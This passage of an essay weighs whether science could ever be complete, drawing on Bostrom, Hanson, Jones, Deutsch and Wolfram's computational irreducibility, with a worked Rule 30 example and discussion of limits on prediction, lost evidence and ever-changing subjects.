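The comparison assumes the box is finite. If every handful of sand made the box bigger, it might never fill. Bostrom also mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology could be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, perhaps because every society that could afford it had banned it.

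Even if the conjecture is true, completing technology would not necessarily complete science. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that a living organism caused the fermentation, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists found out how it relieves pain. People can also learn something without gaining a new capability, as when astronomers work out how a distant galaxy formed.

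A civilization with every possible instrument would still have to use them. It would have to point even a perfect telescope in every direction, and some experiments might take centuries. So even if finding things out is itself a capability, and the civilization could therefore answer every answerable question, it might not have done so yet.

### Whether the important discoveries would run out

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" where no practical purpose requires human effort. In a passage quoted in investor Steve Jurvetson's review on steve.blog, Bostrom says he thinks objective interestingness will probably peak around the time people develop superintelligent machines. It might stay extremely high for a decade or so, then gradually fall far below its level in even the more stagnant periods of history, because people may already have made the most important discoveries.

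The forecast is plausible because a great discovery can happen only once. No biologist can discover evolution by natural selection again, and a thousand findings about the mating habits of beetles may not add up to anything as important. But Bostrom doesn't say how to measure interestingness or estimate how many great discoveries are left. In the review *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) notes that the book tries out ideas and hedges on several key questions. *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025) includes a more playful version, in which people with very long lives save some mysteries for later because "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity."

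The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about value. He accepts that people will always be able to find new things, because the number of possible combinations is vast. But he expects that within a million years each new discovery will have close substitutes among billions of old ones, so finding it will add little. This is convincing for songs, since someone with a million excellent songs hardly needs another, but less so for explanations, because knowing what causes one disease is no substitute for knowing what causes another.

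Science could also stop before the important truths ran out. The physics blog Backreaction (2018) notes that Horgan's *The End of Science* considers two possible barriers, that people have discovered everything discoverable or that they are not clever enough to go further. More capable machines could help only with the second.

### Whether ideas combine without limit

Jurvetson thinks Bostrom's forecast is wrong because each new idea combines earlier ones, so the supply of ideas has no upper bound. He writes that the number of possible pairings grows exponentially, but that is true only if combinations of every size are counted. Forty ideas make 780 pairs and about a trillion combinations of all sizes.

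How many of these are important is a separate question. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) treats ideas as recipes made from a list of ingredients, with each recipe's quality drawn at random. Jones recalls that the economist George Akerlof, on hearing how many combinations there are, asked whether most of them weren't like "chicken ice cream".

If the chance that a recipe reaches a given quality falls exponentially as that quality rises, the best recipe found improves only with the logarithm of the number tried. Twenty ingredients can be combined in about a million ways and 40 in about a trillion, but the best of the trillion recipes is only about twice as good as the best of the million. If quality has a ceiling, cooks can keep breaking the record forever, by smaller and smaller amounts, without passing that ceiling.

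For technology, only the best recipe matters, because people can stop using the others. Truths don't replace each other, so for science it makes more sense to count the findings that meet a fixed standard. If a constant share of combinations meets that standard, important findings never run out, as with the pairs of ideas in the case of computer chips, and Jurvetson is right.

But the share will fall if a few principles explain most combinations, as the rules of arithmetic cover every possible sum. Explanations could then be complete even though the catalogue of combinations, like that of chemical mixtures, never would be.

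An increasing rate of discovery also wouldn't settle whether discovery has an end point. Jones, quoted by New Savanna (2019), suggests that the age of discovery "may accelerate right up until the end, and then end."

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that progress "has no necessary end" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2011). According to Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* (2025), Deutsch reasons that people are fallible, so all their knowledge is tentative and open to improvement, and even a "theory of everything" would not be final.

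Fallibility means that scientists could never be certain they had finished, but it doesn't rule out their finishing. Similarly, someone who has filled in a crossword without seeing the solution may have every letter right. Strange Loop Canon's *Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity* also questions whether humility about what we know can support a prediction of boundless progress.

Deutsch's better argument is that small-scale processes give rise to things, such as minds and ideas, that need explanations of their own. This is a good reason to expect a great deal of science to remain after physicists have the right laws, but not an infinite amount. Deutsch also told Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery." If so, people can eventually answer any worthwhile question, and science goes on forever only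 if new ones keep appearing.

### Rule 30, worked by hand

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram asks whether AI could solve all the remaining questions in science and answers "inevitably and firmly no". His reason is computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through its steps.

His favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells, with a rule that determines the next row. Each cell's new colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, as the programming exercise *Rule 30* explains.

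Rule 30 works as follows. Look at a cell and its right-hand neighbour. If at least one of them is black, the cell's new colour is the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's colour. If both are white, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are:

```
row 0   0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0
row 1   0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
row 2   0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0
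row 3   0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0
row 4   0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0
row 5   1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

For example, the middle cell of row 1 is black, so the cell below it in row 2 takes the opposite colour to the middle cell's left-hand neighbour in row 1. That neighbour is black, so the new cell is white.

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and no simple pattern appears later. Wolfram reports in *A New Kind of Science* that 500,768 of the column's first million cells are black and that the sequence doesn't repeat within those million steps. Working out the millionth cell directly takes about a trillion updates. Under a simpler rule, which makes a cell black if it or either neighbour is black, the middle cell is always black, so there is no need to work through the steps.

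Even rule 30 has predictable parts. The last black cell on the right has only white cells beyond it, so the cell to its left changes colour in every row. That cell is black in row 1 and white in row 2, so it must be white in row one million. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) follows 121 diagonals near the right-hand edge for about a trillion rows. Wolfram calls such regularities pockets of reducibility. He thinks that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them, and that scientists mostly work by finding them.

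Wolfram did not treat the absence of a shortcut for the middle column as proven. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he invited people to find a much quicker way to compute the column's nth cell or prove that none exists. His general argument relies on what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, the computations performed by natural processes, brains and computers share the same upper limit of sophistication, so no predictor can systematically work out what nature will do faster than nature does it.

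The principle is an unproven hypothesis. It has some support from mathematics, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. But Turing's result only rules out a method that works in every case, so it doesn't show that any particular storm or cell lacks a shortcut.

### Wolfram's neural-network experiments

Wolfram tested whether neural networks could find shortcuts. He trained one with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour. Given the first half of a new pattern, the network had to predict the rest. It mostly succeeded where the pattern was simple, but was usually only vaguely right where the pattern was complicated. More training helped, but the improvement seemed to be levelling off.

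Wolfram found the same thing with the three-body problem, predicting how three masses move under each other's gravity. The network predicted simple paths fairly well and complicated ones badly. Another network had to compress each cellular-automaton image into two numbers and then reconstruct it, which it did poorly. In an even simpler test, small networks saw part of a wave and had to continue it. They matched the part they had seen but failed on the rest, although Wolfram acknowledges that training on many kinds of wave would solve this.

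These experiments show that a network can match examples without learning the process behind them, but they are weak evidence that no shortcut exists. The networks were tiny by current standards, and a network can fail to learn an easy method. For example, networks often struggle to learn whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, which a child can find out by counting. A modern AI agent could also write a program that runs the rule, which Wolfram's networks could not do. Wolfram accepts that this would give the right answer, but the program would have to carry out every step rather than take a shortcut.

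AlphaFold is harder for Wolfram's argument to explain, because it predicts a protein's shape without simulating the folding. He suggests that it found previously unknown pockets of reducibility, and that people count its predictions as successes partly because they care about the general shape rather than the position of every atom. This is reasonable, but it weakens his conclusion, because if the features people care about often lie in such pockets, AI could answer a large share of the important questions even if there were no shortcut to most of the details.

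### Irreducibility and the kinds of completeness

We can know all the laws of a system even if it is irreducible. Rule 30, for example, can be stated in two sentences, and someone who knows them knows every law of that system.

Irreducibility is only a modest obstacle to a complete catalogue. A computer can list the first million cells of the middle column by running the rule. Biologists can record species, and astronomers can record stars, without predicting them from physics. A system that runs forever cannot be catalogued completely, but that would be true even if every entry were easy to calculate.

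Wolfram's argument matters most for completeness of explanation. Even there, people can often get an answer without a shortcut, by running an experiment or by simulating each step on a computer that is faster than the system. The exceptions are questions with no time limit, such as whether a pattern will ever repeat, because a billion steps without a repeat can't show that it never will. Gödel's theorem creates a similar difficulty for proofs.

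People also don't usually want every detail. Nobody can follow all the molecules in a tyre, but a simple law relates the pressure to the temperature and explains why tyres go soft in cold weather. Wolfram replies that nature often forces particular questions on people, who can't choose only the easy ones. A doctor, for example, needs to know what will happen to this patient, not just to patients on average.

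Wolfram also argues that there will always be more pockets of reducibility to discover, though he writes that it isn't clear how significant the undiscovered ones will be. His argument therefore refutes the idea that AI could work out everything in advance, but not the weaker claim that people could one day answer nearly every important question.

### Limits on prediction and observation

Some limits come from missing measurements, and more computing power does less to overcome them. Detailed weather forecasts lose most of their value after about two weeks. The usual explanation, due largely to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, is that small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they swamp the forecast. Errors in the smallest features, such as individual gusts, grow fastest. Suppose measuring features half as large adds five days to the forecast, halving the size again adds two and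 a half, and so on. Meteorologists will then gain less than ten days in total, however many times they halve the size.

This differs from irreducibility. Someone who knows the starting row of rule 30 exactly still has to work through the steps, whereas a meteorologist with a fast enough computer would still lack exact measurements. Better instruments and models would improve forecasts up to the limit, but probably not far past it. The best reply is that explaining the weather doesn't require forecasting it. Meteorologists can explain why storms form and predict that London will be warmer in July than in January, without knowing whether it will rain there on a particular July day.

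Evidence about the past disappears. The oldest DNA biologists have read is about two million years old, and the last dinosaurs, apart from birds, died out 66 million years ago, so their DNA is almost certainly gone. But researchers can easily give up on a question too early. The colour of dinosaurs seemed unknowable until around 2010, when palaeontologists identified the remains of pigment structures in fossil feathers. Better instruments can find traces that people didn't know existed, and more computing power makes it possible to combine many faint clues. Neither can recover a conversation that nobody recorded, or the light reflected into space from living dinosaurs, which is now at least 66 million light years away and moving too fast for anything to catch.

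Parts of the universe are also out of reach. Because the universe's expansion is speeding up, light leaving a galaxy today from more than roughly 16 billion light years away will never arrive here, however good our telescopes and computers become. Physical laws seem to be the same everywhere astronomers have looked, so the hidden regions probably contain more of the same. This is a good reason to think that we could find all the laws without being able to catalogue every galaxy, though it is an extrapolation that nobody can check.

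Finally, different theories can fit the same data. The numbers 1, 2, 4 could come from doubling each time, which makes the next number 8, or from adding 1, then 2, then 3, which makes it 7. Observing the next number would decide between these two rules, and most scientific disputes can probably be settled by further observation too. More computing can help by finding an experiment for which the rival theories predict different results.

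Quantum theory may be an exception. In the many-worlds version, which Deutsch favours, every possible result of a measurement happens in some world. In the pilot-wave version, only one result happens, and a wave guides each particle to it. In its usual form, the pilot-wave version gives the same predictions as standard quantum theory, so experiments haven't distinguished between them. Physics Today's *The Beginning of Infinity*, a critical review of Deutsch's book, says he doesn't do justice to the alternatives. If no observation could distinguish two theories, one might reply that the choice between them isn't a question for empirical science. That would preserve the claim that empirical science can be complete, but physicists would still not know what happens during a measurement.

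### Subjects that keep changing

An electron behaves today as it did a billion years ago, but flu viruses change every year. Even if virologists knew everything about the strains of 2026, they would have new ones to study in 2030. They might have a complete theory of how viruses evolve and still be unable to predict the next important mutation, which can depend on a chance copying error in one infected person.

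Societies are harder still, because people respond to what researchers learn about them. If economists show that share prices rise every January, investors will buy in December and the pattern may disappear. The philosopher Karl Popper, whom Deutsch admires, argued that a society's future also depends on what its members will discover. Nobody can fully predict those discoveries without already having made them.

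Some general principles could remain true throughout. In any century, prices tend to rise when goods become scarce, and organisms that leave more descendants become more common. Bostrom allows for both fixed principles and endless change. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he compares life in a world that has stopped developing to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from a fixed set of rules. In another, which Jurvetson quotes with approval, he says that people who seek meaning in describing changing patterns are less likely ever to run out of material than those who look for timeless truths, though he adds that other minds would find the patterns far more efficiently.

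Faster research could shrink the backlog of open questions even in a subject that keeps changing. Suppose 100 important new questions arise each year and researchers answer 10% of the open ones. The backlog will settle at about 1,000, where researchers answer 100 questions a year, as many as arise. If automation lets them answer 50% a year, the backlog will fall to about 200. It will never reach zero, but a field with 200 open questions and a million answered ones could reasonably be called largely complete.

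Faster research may also make the things being studied change faster. New drugs lead to resistant bacteria, and new technologies change how people work and vote. If the number of new questions rises fivefold, to 500 a year, the backlog in this example goes back to 1,000. Some answers would also be out of date when researchers found them. By the time researchers have seen how a new way of teaching five-year-olds affects them at 70, schools may teach in a completely different way.
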